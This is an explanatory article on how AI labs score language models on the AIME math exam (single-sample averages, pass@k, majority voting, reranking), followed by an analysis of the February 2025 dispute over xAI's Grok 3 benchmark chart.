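# How AI Labs Score AIME Results: Single Answers, Majority Votes and the Grok 3 Chart Dispute

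## The AIME exam and the ways of scoring a model on it

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a contest for strong high-school students in the United States. Since 2024 it has also been a standard test for AI language models, but the companies that publish AIME results use different scoring methods. The choice of method can change a model's score by ten points or more. In February 2025, it led to a public dispute over a chart in which xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, compared its model Grok 3 with OpenAI's o3-mini.

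Five months earlier, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) had published scores that show the size of this effect. It introduced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and gave three scores for it on the 2024 exam. o1 averaged 74% (11.1 of 15 problems) with a single attempt per problem, 83% (12.5) when OpenAI took the most common answer among 64 attempts, and 93% (13.9) when a learned scoring function picked the best of 1,000 attempts. The announcement also ranked o1 among the top 500 students in the country, but it based that ranking on the 13.9 score, which required 1,000 attempts per problem and a scoring function, while students submit only one answer per problem.

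### The exam

The Mathematical Association of America (MAA) offers the AIME to students who have done very well on its AMC 10 and AMC 12 contests. The exam has 15 questions and lasts three hours, and every answer is an integer from 0 to 999. The best scorers can advance to the USA Mathematical Olympiad. The score is the number of correct answers, with no partial credit and no penalty for a wrong one, according to the MAA's manual for the 2008 exam. Vals AI, a company that benchmarks commercial models, puts the historical median at 4 to 6 correct answers on its *AIME* page.

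OpenAI said it chose the exam because the best models did so well on GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (harder school and competition problems) that the scores no longer separated one model from another. The AIME was much harder, and its integer answers are easy to mark by machine. Vals AI tells each model to put its final answer in a box, then extracts the answer and compares it with the key. Free-form answers need an extra step, because the same value can be written in different ways. Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, ran their models' answers through an algebra library so that 1/√3 and √3/3 would count as the same answer.

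A new AIME also comes out every year, so a lab can test a model on problems that did not exist when it collected the training data. This has kept the AIME in use after older exams stopped being useful as tests. Vals AI has retired its benchmark of the 2024 and 2025 exams, on which the top model had reached 98.13% by April 2026. But *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a model report from November 2026, still has a row for the 2026 AIME.

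The drawback of the AIME is that its two exams a year have only 30 problems in total, so each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) warns that one or two lucky answers can change how models rank.

### The rules

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Under greedy decoding, the software always picks the most likely token, so the same question should produce the same answer each time. For reasoning models, labs more often have the software pick tokens at random according to their probabilities. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model, explains that the company did this because greedy decoding made its models' long answers repetitive. Each complete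 attempt at a problem is called a sample. Samples are independent of one another, and two samples for the same problem can end in different answers.

Pass@1 is the simplest scoring rule and the closest to how a student takes the exam. The tester samples one response per problem and marks its final answer. The score is the share of problems answered correctly.

A single run through 30 problems is a noisy measurement, though. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) lists 64 runs of one mid-sized DeepSeek model on AIME 2024. The first run scored 63.3% and the second 80%, with nothing changed except the random draws; the average over all 64 was 71.8%. Labs therefore usually run the exam many times and report the mean. *DeepSeek-R1* gives the formula for each problem as

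pass@1 = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ) / k

where pᵢ is 1 if the i-th sample is correct and 0 if it isn't, and k is 64 for the AIME. Some papers call this avg@64. The repetition gives the model no help. If it has an even chance on some problem, it earns about half a point there, however many samples the tester draws, and extra samples only make the estimate steadier. OpenAI's unrounded figure for o1, 74.4%, must be such an average, because it comes to 22.3 problems out of 30. Practice varies a good deal. Vals AI averages 8 runs, and a table that Hochlehnert and colleagues compiled of published models has entries from 1 run to 64.

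Pass@k is far more generous. The tester draws k samples, marks all of them against the answer key, and counts the problem as solved if at least one is correct. The rule comes from programming. Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues (2019), in *SPoC*, searched for programs that would pass a set of tests within a budget of 100 compilations. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the OpenAI paper that introduced the code-writing model Codex, credit them with the metric and supply the estimator that is now standard. Drawing exactly k samples and checking for a success gives a noisy result, so Chen and colleagues draw a larger number n, count the c correct ones, and calculate

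pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

averaged over all problems. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples out of n, and C(n−c, k) is the number of ways to choose k that are all wrong. The fraction is thus the chance that a random handful of k contains no correct answer, and subtracting it from 1 leaves the chance that it contains at least one.

Suppose a model produces ten samples on a problem and five are right. There are 210 ways to choose four of the samples, and in 5 of them every sample is wrong, so pass@4 is 1 − 5/210, or 98%. For k = 1 the formula reduces to the average, c/n, which here is 50%. Putting that average into the simpler formula 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ would give 94% for pass@4, but Chen and colleagues show that this estimate is biased.

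They also describe pass@k as the score of the best of k samples, chosen by an oracle that already knows the tests. This can be realistic for code, since a programmer often has tests to run, but someone sitting the AIME has no answer key. A program that guessed at random among the thousand possible answers would score 0.1% under pass@1 and about 63% under pass@1000, which allows a thousand tries per problem. Lewkowycz and colleagues preferred other metrics partly because pass@k counts as correct more samples that reach the right number by bad reasoning. With real models, the gap between pass@k and the average score is already visible at small k. *Can Computation from Earlier Problems Help LLMs Solve New Ones?* (2026) took four samples per problem from a small DeepSeek model on AIME 2025, and the same samples gave an average of 33.3% and a pass@4 of 46.7%.

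In cons@64, or majority voting, the tester draws 64 samples per problem, groups identical final answers and submits the answer from the largest group. The tester checks only that answer against the answer key. The largest group doesn't have to be a majority. If 20 samples agree on the correct integer and the other 44 are scattered over different wrong ones, the problem counts as fully solved under cons@64 and as 31% solved under pass@1. One round of voting yields a whole number of solved problems, and o1's 83.3% is 25 out of 30.

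Majority voting over a model's answers goes back to Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They replaced the single greedy answer with a vote over 40 sampled ones, and the accuracy of Google's PaLM model on GSM8K rose from 56.5% to 74.4%. They noted that the vote works only where final answers come from a fixed set, since otherwise there is no simple way to tell which samples agree. The AIME meets that condition because every answer is an integer from 0 to 999.

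Best-of-N with reranking also submits one answer, but a scoring function chooses it. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) used a second model, which they called a verifier, as the scorer. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each solution by whether its final answer was right, and trained the verifier to predict the label. For each test problem, they sampled 100 new solutions and submitted the one the verifier rated highest. They used the answer key for the training problems to train the verifier, but did not use an answer key to choose the test submissions. OpenAI did something similar with o1's 1,000 samples, though it described the scorer only as "a learned scoring function".

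The scorer can be much cruder than that. Chen and colleagues ranked programs by the average log-probability the model had assigned to their tokens. One version of Codex solved 37.7% of their problems with one sample. With 100 samples per problem, it solved 44.5% when they took the top-ranked program and 77.5% when they used the tests as an oracle to pick a correct one.

Reranking also has a counting formula. *V-STaR* (2024), a paper on training verifiers, ranks N samples from best to worst by score and calculates the chance that the top-ranked sample in a random subset of k is correct. The sample in place i, counting from zero, ranks first in C(N−i−1, k−1) of the C(N, k) possible subsets, because the other k − 1 samples must all rank below it. Adding up these fractions for the correct samples gives the expected score. The paper's worked example has ten samples, with correct ones in places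 0, 2, 3, 5 and 7, which gives a best-of-4 score of 143/210, or 68%. The same samples score 50% under pass@1 and 98% under pass@4, and a better scorer would bring the best-of-4 score closer to 98%.

OpenAI has also used a stricter rule. When it launched the Pro mode of o1 in December 2024, it gave credit for a question only if all four answers were correct, as The Decoder's *OpenAI launches o1 and ChatGPT Pro for 200 per month* reported. On the ten samples above, that rule would give 2%. For programming contests, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pro* describes the submission as the worst of four samples.

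### Labels that get mixed up

The names of these scoring methods vary more than the methods themselves. *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024), from Alibaba's Qwen team, came out in the same month as o1 and reported AIME results as counts out of 30. One of the team's older models solved 6 problems with a single greedy answer, 8 by majority vote over 64 answers, 9 by reranking 64 answers and 11 by reranking 256. OpenAI reported the same kinds of measurement under different names. *Ask-E* (2026), a paper on generating maths questions, uses another name for averaged pass@1.

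| Label | Where it appears | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| avg@8 | *Ask-E* | pass@1, averaged over 8 samples |
| test@N | Cobbe and colleagues | pass@k, with k = N |
| maj1@k | Lewkowycz and colleagues | majority vote of k samples |
| maj@64 | *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* | cons@64 |
| rm@256 | *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* | best of 256, reranked by a reward model |

The phrase "64 samples" can refer to two different scoring rules. *DeepSeek-R1* uses both: it averages 64 samples to get pass@1, and for AIME 2024 it also takes the majority vote of 64. R1-Zero, an earlier model in the same line, scored 77.9% by the average and 86.7% by the vote. *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025) describes its AIME setup as "we estimate pass@1 with 64 samples", which is an average. A chart caption might easily omit "pass@1", and readers then couldn't tell whether the score was an average or a majority vote.

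Such mistakes appear in published work. *DeepSeek in Healthcare* (2025), a survey of medical uses, gives DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on AIME 2024 as 86.7%. DeepSeek's own pass@1 figure for R1 is 79.8%, and 86.7% is what R1-Zero got by voting, so the survey probably used the wrong model's score and the wrong scoring rule. OpenAI's o1 announcement gives the older model GPT-4o's AIME score as 12% in the text, but its appendix lists 9.3% for pass@1 and 13.4% for cons@64. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* reports 96.7% on AIME 2026 under pass@32, which requires only one success in 32 tries, while the similar 96.88% that Vals AI measured for OpenAI's GPT 5.2 on the two previous years' exams is an average of single tries.

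Specialists make the same mistake. Machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert wrote Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024) on the day OpenAI previewed o3, its next model. The version he emailed to subscribers used "pass@" for results that he took to be majority votes over as many as 1,024 samples. He corrected the web version the same day, admitting that he "was using pass@ terminology loosely". Pass@1024 would mean that the right answer appeared at least once among the 1,024 samples, and the proper term for a vote was consensus or majority voting. The post also noted that readers often missed what the shading meant in OpenAI's bar charts. The solid part of each bar was pass@1 and the paler part on top was the majority vote over 64 samples, as OpenAI had explained in one figure caption in the first o1 post.

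## Why voting and reranking raise the score, and when they fail

An AIME problem that a model gets right in 40% of samples adds 0.4 of a problem to its pass@1 score. In a majority vote, the result also depends on how the wrong answers are spread. If the other 60% of samples are scattered over many of the thousand possible answers, with no wrong answer above 10%, the correct answer wins a vote of 64 samples more than 99% of the time. If the other 60% all give the same wrong answer, that answer wins about 95% of the time, and taking more samples makes that outcome more likely.

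### How the vote settles

*Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) contains a proof that the vote converges on the model's most likely answer as the number of samples grows, whether or not that answer is correct. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) gives a bound on how fast this happens:

chance that the vote returns the most likely answer ≥ 1 − (m − 1) · e^(−Kγ²/2)

K is the number of samples, m is the number of different answers the model might give, and γ is the gap in probability between the most likely answer and the runner-up. The derivation compares the most likely answer with one rival at a time, adding 1 to a total for each vote for the most likely answer and subtracting 1 for each vote for the rival. The expected total is at least Kγ, and Hoeffding's inequality puts an upper limit on the chance that the total is zero or below. Adding these upper limits for all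 m − 1 rivals gives the formula.

Halving the gap quadruples the number of samples the vote needs, because that number varies with the inverse square of the gap. Lewkowycz and colleagues had worked out a similar rule of thumb, that identifying the leading answer with 95% confidence can take up to about 4/γ² samples, where γ is the gap. A gap of 25 percentage points therefore needs at most about 64 samples, but a gap of 5 points may need 1,600. The same researchers estimated that 64 samples can pick out a leading answer that comes up only about 6% of the time, provided every other answer is much rarer. This helps on the AIME, where wrong answers can be spread over 999 integers.

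*Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that, as the number of sampled answers grows, the vote's success rate on a problem tends to 1 if the correct answer is likelier than the competing wrong answer, to 0 if it is less likely, and to one half if the two are tied. So a large vote in effect rounds the model's success rate on each problem up to 1 or down to 0, and the exam score rises if the gains from rounding up exceed the losses from rounding down.

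### A worked example

Suppose a model takes a 15-problem exam. On each of ten problems, a single sample has a 95% chance of being correct. On each of three others, the chance is 50%, and the wrong answers are spread over different values. On each of the remaining two, the chance is only 20%, and one particular wrong answer comes up 50% of the time. The table gives the expected number of problems solved.

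| Problems | Chance of correct sample | Pass@1 | Cons@64 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 9.5 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 50%, scattered errors | 1.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 20%, one wrong answer at 50% | 0.4 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | | 11.4 (76%) | about 13 (87%) | about 15 (100%) |

Most of the 11-point gain from voting comes from the three middling problems, which go from half solved to fully solved. The ten easy ones together add half a problem. On the last two, voting loses the combined 0.4 of a problem that single samples score on average, because the correct answer has only about a 0.1% chance of winning the vote. Pass@64 counts both as solved, since for each, the chance that all 64 samples are wrong is below one in a million.

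Voting lowers the score if enough of the problems are hard. On an exam with five of the easy problems and ten of the hard ones, pass@1 would be 6.75 and cons@64 would be 5. *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (2024) found that accuracy often rises and then falls as samples are added, because extra samples help on easy questions and hurt on difficult ones. The fall can come late because a wrong answer that is only slightly more common than the right one needs many samples to win reliably.

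More varied sampling can also raise pass@64 while lowering cons@64. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) points out that even a small chance of a correct sample helps when the best attempt is selected using the answer key, while a majority vote needs the correct answer to be the most likely one.

### Measured gains from voting

The first version of *DeepSeek-R1*, from January 2025, reports that R1-Zero scored 71.0% on AIME 2024 under pass@1 and 86.7% under a vote of 64, a gain of 15.7 points. A later version reports 77.9% for pass@1, which cuts the gain to 8.8 points. In the first version, R1-Zero was 3.4 points behind o1 on pass@1 but one problem ahead under voting.

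Two papers report similar measurements for AIME 2025. In *Deep Think with Confidence*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) generated 4,096 attempts per problem, drew 512 of them for each vote, and averaged the results over 64 draws. In the Meta paper *The Majority is not always right*, Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) generated 128 attempts per problem and split them into 16 groups of eight.

| Model | AIME | Votes | Pass@1 | Majority vote | Gain | Source |
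|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, reasoning mode off | 2025 | 8 | 10.0% | 15.4% | 5.4 | Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues |
| o1-mini | 2024 | 64 | 63.6% | 80.0% | 16.4 | *DeepSeek-R1* |
| Qwen3-8B | 2025 | 8 | 69.3% | 78.7% | 9.4 | Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues |
| R1-Zero, first version of report | 2024 | 64 | 71.0% | 86.7% | 15.7 | *DeepSeek-R1* |
| Qwen3-32B | 2025 | 512 | 71.7% | 80.1% | 8.4 | Fu and colleagues |
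| o1 | 2024 | 64 | 74.4% | 83.3% | 8.9 | OpenAI |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2025 | 512 | 91.8% | 97.0% | 5.2 | Fu and colleagues |

Voting helps models in the middle of the range most. A weak model's most common answer is seldom correct, so voting adds little. A strong model has few points left to gain. Voting raised GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, from 91.8% to 97%, but it can add at most two points for a model that already averages 98%, as the best ones now do on these exams.

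Voting did much less for o1 on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. The appendix to OpenAI's o1 announcement gives 77.3% for pass@1 and 78.0% for cons@64. Physics rose from 92.8% to 94.2% and chemistry from 64.7% to 65.6%, while biology fell from 69.2% to 68.4%. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks*, a Microsoft report by Balachandran, Chen and colleagues, puts the number of biology questions at only 19, so the drop was from an average of 13.1 correct answers in single samples to 13 with voting.

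The format probably explains part of the difference from the AIME. A four-option question has only three wrong answers, so errors can't scatter much. The kind of error may matter too. Balachandran and colleagues suggest that the physics questions break down into simple mathematical steps, while biology and chemistry depend more on knowledge. Arithmetic slips tend to produce different wrong numbers, but a model that lacks a fact may well choose the same wrong option every time, and voting can't correct that.

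Adding a second model to the vote can help if its most common wrong answers differ from the first model's. In *Best-of-∞*, Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (2025) estimated the scores that models would reach on AIME 2025 with unlimited votes. GPT-OSS-20B would reach 90.0% and a weaker Nvidia model 73.0%, but a weighted vote of the two would reach 93.3%. That figure overstates the method's benefit, because choosing the best weights requires knowing the correct answers. In a fairer test, they fitted weights on the 2024 exam and applied them to the 2025 one. The mixture matched or beat its best single model in 106 of 165 three-model combinations.

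### What a reranker can recover

In the worked example, voting fails on the last two problems. Of the 64 samples for each, about 13 are correct, but 32 share the same wrong answer and 19 have other wrong answers. A scorer that always rated correct solutions above wrong ones would recover both problems and raise the total from 13 to 15. A scorer whose ratings were no better than chance would pick a random sample on every problem, and the total would drop to the pass@1 score of 11.4. The total could be even lower if the scorer rated the most common wrong answer highest.

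Adding samples is also riskier for a reranker than for a vote. A single wrong solution rated too highly is enough to lose the problem, and every extra sample is another chance for one to appear. A vote can still come out right despite one odd sample. Komiyama and colleagues likewise describe voting as robust to "reward hacking", the exploitation of flaws in a scorer.

In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi, 2025), Google researchers describe a real problem much like those last two. They sampled 200 solutions from Gemini 1.5 Pro for each of 15 problems from AIME 2024. On one problem, 124 samples gave the answer 1 and only one gave the correct answer, 601. The same model then checked every solution repeatedly, rewriting it as a theorem with lemmas and proofs and looking for errors. The correct solution scored 98%, and no solution that ended in 1 scored above 36%.

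Over all 15 problems, Gemini solved 1 with a single attempt, 4 by a vote of 200, 3 by a vote of 1,000 and 8 with self-checking. These are single runs, so the drop from 4 to 3 means little. The gap between 4 and 8 is more persuasive, but self-checking took a lot of extra computation. The researchers collected 50 ratings for each solution, or 10,000 per problem. When the top solutions scored within 5% of one another but gave different answers, the model also compared them in pairs, 100 times per pair. Without these comparisons, it solved 7 problems.

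Off-the-shelf scorers have done worse on strong models. Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues used two reward models (models trained to rate solutions) to pick one of eight samples from Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025. The picks were right 70.9% and 69.6% of the time, hardly better than the 69.3% for a single sample and far below the 78.7% for a vote. At least one of the eight samples was right 83.5% of the time, so the scorers missed most of the possible gain. With the much weaker Qwen3-1.7B, the better reward model reached 18.6%, compared with 15.4% for the vote. Perhaps scorers catch a weak model's crude errors more easily than a stronger model's subtle ones.

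Komiyama and colleagues also found that, with five samples per problem from GPT-OSS-20B, voting beat both reward models and language models acting as judges. OpenAI's scorer, however, beat voting by about ten points with o1, though it chose from 1,000 samples and the vote used only 64.

Fu and colleagues combined the two methods. They scored each attempt by the model's confidence, measured by how strongly it favoured particular tokens as it wrote. They kept the most confident tenth of the 512 attempts and took a vote among those, weighted by confidence. When they measured confidence over the last 2,048 tokens, this raised GPT-OSS-120B's score on AIME 2025 from 97.0% to 99.9%. The same settings lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 82.6% to 75.7%, because the model was sometimes most confident when it was wrong. With another confidence measure, keeping the top tenth helped in 12 of 20 combinations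 of model and exam and hurt in the other eight.

Even a perfect reranker can't choose an answer that no sample contains. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) measured this limit for three open models on 150 contest problems, including AIME 2026. A majority vote over 16 samples was right in 78.4% of cases, and at least one of the 16 samples was right in 87.7%. When the vote was wrong, the correct answer was among the samples only 43% of the time, so no reranker could have fixed more than that share of the errors.

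They also tried to correct the vote with new evidence. Eight more samples from the same model almost never overturned it, as expected if the vote had already found the answer the model gives most often. Having the model write eight programs to compute the answer worked better. They changed the voted answer only when at least six programs agreed on a different one, which corrected 2.6 errors per 100 cases and introduced none.

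Some published "best-of-N" scores are this upper limit. Balachandran and colleagues ran each model five times on AIME 2025 and counted a problem as solved if any of the five answers matched the answer key, which is pass@5. This raised o1 from an average of 73.3% to 96.7%, o3-mini at high reasoning effort from 78.0% to 90.0%, and DeepSeek-R1 from 56.0% to 80.0%. The leader changes from o3-mini to o1, but getting these scores in practice would require a perfect scorer.

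### What 64 samples cost

Cons@64 takes about 64 times as many output tokens as answering each problem once. Fu and colleagues counted 323 million tokens for GPT-OSS-120B's 512 attempts at each of the 30 problems of AIME 2025, or about 21,000 per attempt. At that rate, one run through the exam takes about 0.6 million tokens and cons@64 takes about 40 million. A lab that averages 64 runs to estimate pass@1 uses just as many tokens as it would for cons@64. But a user needs only one sample per problem to get pass@1 accuracy, and all 64 to get cons@64 accuracy.

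Many of those samples are unnecessary, because the vote on an easy problem settles early. Komiyama and colleagues sampled only until they had enough evidence that the leading answer would stay ahead. On MATH500, a set of easier competition problems, an average of about 10 samples matched the accuracy of a fixed vote of 100. Fu and colleagues cut off low-confidence attempts partway and stopped sampling once 95% of the weighted vote agreed. For GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2025, this cut token use by 84.7%, to 49 million, and scored 97.9%, slightly above the full vote.

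## The February 2025 dispute over xAI's Grok 3 chart

xAI introduced Grok 3 on Monday, 17 February 2025, in a livestream on X that Musk hosted. Musk claimed that it beat rivals such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek's V3 in mathematics, science and coding, as CJR reported. The next day, Grok's account on X called it the "world's smartest AI". Wccftech's *xAI Claims Grok 3 Is The World's Smartest AI* (2025) noted that critics were already asking why xAI had shown no scores on harder tests such as FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam.

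xAI had published very little to go with the livestream. *Go Grok Yourself*, a long roundup of early reactions, complained that there was no model card (the document in which a lab describes a model and its tests) and, at the time of writing, not even a blog post. It also quoted an X user who had added scores for OpenAI's o3 to the livestream chart because xAI had left them out. OpenAI had announced o3 by then but had not released it.

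### From the livestream to the quarrel

The bars for xAI's reasoning models came in two shades, and viewers didn't know what the paler part meant. Lambert raised this the day after the livestream in Interconnects' *Grok 3 and an accelerating AI roadmap*, asking "what do the shaded regions on the above plots show?" He pointed out that without the details nobody could tell how much computation went into each score. He was otherwise impressed with the model, but wanted readers to treat the results with some caution. xAI had shown four evaluations, while DeepSeek and Google had launched their reasoning models with 10 to 20.

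On the same day, an X user called wh posted the AIME 2025 chart and wrote that if "the light blue part is best of N scores", then Grok 3 was really at about o1's level and xAI was around nine months behind OpenAI. The news site LatestLY (2025) later reprinted this post and the main ones that followed.

xAI named the rule on 19 February, in xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025). "With our highest level of test-time compute (cons@64)", Grok 3 (Think), the reasoning version of the model, had scored 93.3% on AIME 2025. So the paler part was a majority vote over 64 samples. wh had the wrong name for it but was right that it took many samples.

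The dispute began on 20 February, when Boris Power, who worked on applied research at OpenAI, wrote that it was disappointing to see the Grok team's incentives to "cheat and deceive in evals". He said that "o3-mini is better in every eval compared to grok 3", though he called Grok 3 a decent model that didn't need overselling. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied, "Completely wrong. We just used the same method you guys used", and attached a picture of a benchmark chart.

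A third participant, the pseudonymous DeepSeek enthusiast Teortaxes, had made a new plot of the scores. Some readers took it as an attack on OpenAI and others as an attack on Grok. Teortaxes joked that it was "DeepSeek propaganda", and said in the same post that Grok looked good in the plot and that OpenAI's method for getting its single-sample scores deserved more scrutiny.

In its account of the dispute, LatestLY mistakenly wrote "cons@24" instead of "cons@64", just before explaining that the method runs a query 64 times.

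### The AIME 2025 chart in numbers

The argument was about three bars. Data Phoenix, a newsletter that covered the launch a week later, gave the values for both shades.

| Model | Solid part (pass@1) | Top of the shaded part (cons@64) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 (Think) | 77.3% | 93.3% |
| Grok 3 mini (Think) | 82% | 90.8% |
| o3-mini-high | 86.7% | none |

Google DeepMind used the same two figures for Grok 3 in a comparison table in June 2025 and confirmed in the table's notes that the higher one is a majority vote over 64 answers.

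The o3-mini-high score came from MathArena, an independent leaderboard that tests models on new contests soon after students sit them. Its paper, *MathArena* (2025), averages four answers per problem, with no majority voting. It reports 86.7% for o3-mini on AIME 2025 at high reasoning effort and lists xAI's Grok 3 announcement among the release notes that cited its results. Data Phoenix reports 86.6%, probably the same number cut off instead of rounded. OpenAI later published 86.5% in a chart comparing o3-mini with its open gpt-oss models, so there is little doubt about the approximate score.

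An early account of MathArena's leaderboard, in the newsletter Lemmata (2025), wrongly described the accuracy column as the share of problems that a model got right in all four attempts. The column shows the plain average across attempts. *Control-R* (2025) reproduces the problem-by-problem results for the first of the two 2025 exams, in which o3-mini-high got 10 of the 15 problems right every time. That would be 67%, but its listed accuracy is 80%.

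The order of the three models depends on which part of the bars one reads. With one sample each, o3-mini-high is first, Grok 3 mini is second and Grok 3 is last, more than nine points behind o3-mini-high. By the tops of the bars, Grok 3 is first and o3-mini-high is last. xAI's two models also switch order, because the vote added 16 points to Grok 3's score and only about 9 to Grok 3 mini's.

*MathArena* later tested Grok 3 Mini independently on the same exam and measured 81.7% at high effort, almost exactly the figure xAI showed in the solid part of the model's bar. It also reports 81.7% for o1 at medium effort, so wh's estimate that Grok 3 was about as good as o1 was reasonable for this exam, though slightly generous to the larger Grok model.

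Grok 3's 93.3% is 28 problems out of 30, but Grok 3 mini's 90.8% works out to 27.25 problems. A single round of voting would give a whole number, so xAI probably averaged several rounds, though it didn't mention this in its announcement.

The announcement also reports 95.8% for Grok 3 mini on AIME 2024 without stating a scoring rule. This is most likely another majority vote, because it corresponds to 28.75 problems, again a multiple of a quarter, and xAI's other headline figures were the higher of two scores. For example, the announcement reports 84.6% for Grok 3 on the science test GPQA, also without a rule, and Google DeepMind lists that number under "multiple attempts", with 80.2% for a single attempt. Someone who read only xAI's text would have found the rule for one score and might well have assumed the others were single answers.

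### A vote for o3-mini-high

xAI's chart had no cons@64 score for o3-mini-high on AIME 2025, and there was none for it to copy. OpenAI (2025) had released o3-mini on 31 January, before students sat the exam, so its launch post covered only AIME 2024. MathArena doesn't use voting. OpenAI's later chart has a single number for the model, and neither company seems to have published a voted score since.

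xAI could have produced one itself. The second AIME paper came out on 12 February, five days before the livestream, and o3-mini was already available to some developers through OpenAI's programming interface. *MathArena* puts the average cost of running o3-mini-high once through a contest at $1.92. At that price, 64 runs would have cost about $123. OpenAI could have done the same just as easily, and a voted score would have been a better answer to the chart than an accusation of cheating.

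MathArena's four answers per problem allow a rough guess at how o3-mini-high would score with majority voting. On the first AIME paper, according to *Control-R*, the model solved ten problems every time, problems 5 and 10 three times out of four, problem 13 twice, and problems 14 and 15 never. A vote would probably get problems 5 and 10 right. Lemmata found that the model's mistake on problem 5 was a careless slip in which it listed sets of four digits that don't add up to 18 among those that do. Errors like that tend to produce different wrong answers on different attempts.

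The vote's result on problem 13 is harder to predict. The problem asks for the expected number of regions when random chords divide a disk, and both wrong attempts went wrong at the same step, calculating the chance that two random chords cross. If wrong attempts make the same mistake each time, their answer could tie with the right one or beat it. So the vote would get 12 or 13 problems right on the first paper, where the average was 12. On the second paper the average was 14 of 15, so the vote could add at most one.

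That is 26 to 28 of the 30 problems, or 87% to 93%. Four samples per problem are weak evidence, but the result is consistent with the five runs by Balachandran and colleagues, in which o3-mini at high effort solved 27 of the 30 problems at least once. If both models had been scored by the same voting method, o3-mini-high would probably have tied Grok 3 or finished slightly behind it. xAI's claim to first place might therefore have held up under voting, but its model was well behind on single answers.

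### "The same method you guys used"

Babuschkin was right about how OpenAI drew its charts. OpenAI had used two-shaded bars in its o1 announcement and used them again for o3-mini less than three weeks before the Grok 3 livestream. In both announcements, as in xAI's chart, the shaded part of a bar showed the score from a majority vote of 64 answers.

xAI also didn't hide the method. It named cons@64 the day before Power accused it of deceiving people, and the single-sample scores that critics held against Grok 3 came from xAI's own chart. A company set on deception could have left out the solid parts. However, the explanation came two days after the livestream, by which time the claim of the world's smartest AI had already gone round.

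The critics' better argument is about which models got the shaded majority-vote scores. Data Phoenix pointed out that OpenAI's o3-mini chart used the shading for an older model, o1. The chart was meant to show that o3-mini-high with one sample beat o1 even when o1 had 64. The shading made OpenAI's new model look less impressive by comparison, so OpenAI couldn't be accused of using it to inflate the result. In its own chart, xAI used 64 samples for the model it was promoting and one for the competitor.

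This argument fits the o3-mini chart better than the o1 announcement, where OpenAI reported a voted score for the new model. But OpenAI also published a voted score for the older GPT-4o there, so readers could compare the two models under either scoring rule. On xAI's chart, readers had to ignore the top of xAI's bars to compare Grok 3 with o3-mini-high.

OpenAI's claim that o3-mini-high with one sample beat o1 with 64 depends on o3-mini-high's AIME 2024 score, for which OpenAI has published two different figures. The text description attached to the chart in its o3-mini launch post gives 83.6%, while a later OpenAI chart shows 87.3%. The lower figure isn't obviously a mistake, because the launch post's descriptions also give a GPQA score of 77.0%, which matches the later chart. OpenAI may have measured the model more than once.

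The AIME panels in the later chart are headed "With Tools", and o3-mini has an unexplained asterisk there. Its 86.5% on AIME 2025 almost matches what MathArena got from ordinary prompts, so the asterisk probably marks a result without tools. That makes 87.3% the better figure to quote. Both 87.3% and 83.6% are above o1's voted score of 83.3% in OpenAI's original announcement, though 83.6% is only just above it.

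### "Better in every eval"

Power's own claim is true of single answers on AIME 2025, but it was too strong because xAI had also reported scores on GPQA, the coding test LiveCodeBench, and MMMU, which has questions about images. The table compares the larger Grok 3 with o3-mini-high on the tests for which Grok has single-attempt scores.

| Benchmark | Grok 3, single attempt | Grok 3, vote of 64 | o3-mini-high |
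|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 77.3% | 93.3% | 86.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | 80.2% | 84.6% | 77.0% |
| MMMU | 76.0% | 78.0% | cannot read images |

On GPQA, Grok 3 without any voting was about three points ahead of the score OpenAI reported for o3-mini. *Grok 3 Scales Up*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that xAI's chart gave o3-mini a higher score of 80%, which would make the two models practically tied. The models could not be compared on MMMU because o3-mini has no vision support, and OpenAI told developers to keep using o1 for visual reasoning.

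Grok 3 mini's results are a bigger problem for Power's claim. *Grok 3 Scales Up* reports that the mini model, in its usual mode, beat o3-mini-high on AIME 2024, GPQA and LiveCodeBench, and that extra computation raised its scores further. This doesn't refute Power if he meant only the larger model, but xAI presented the two as a family, and the mini is closer to o3-mini in size.

The larger model's LiveCodeBench result is harder to judge. xAI reported 79.4% without saying how it scored the answers. Buntz (2025), in *Google’s Gemini 2.5 Pro model tops LMArena by close to 40 points*, reported 74.1% for o3-mini from a table that Google published in March. If xAI's figure is a majority vote, as its GPQA figure was, the model's single-answer score could be above or below 74.1%.

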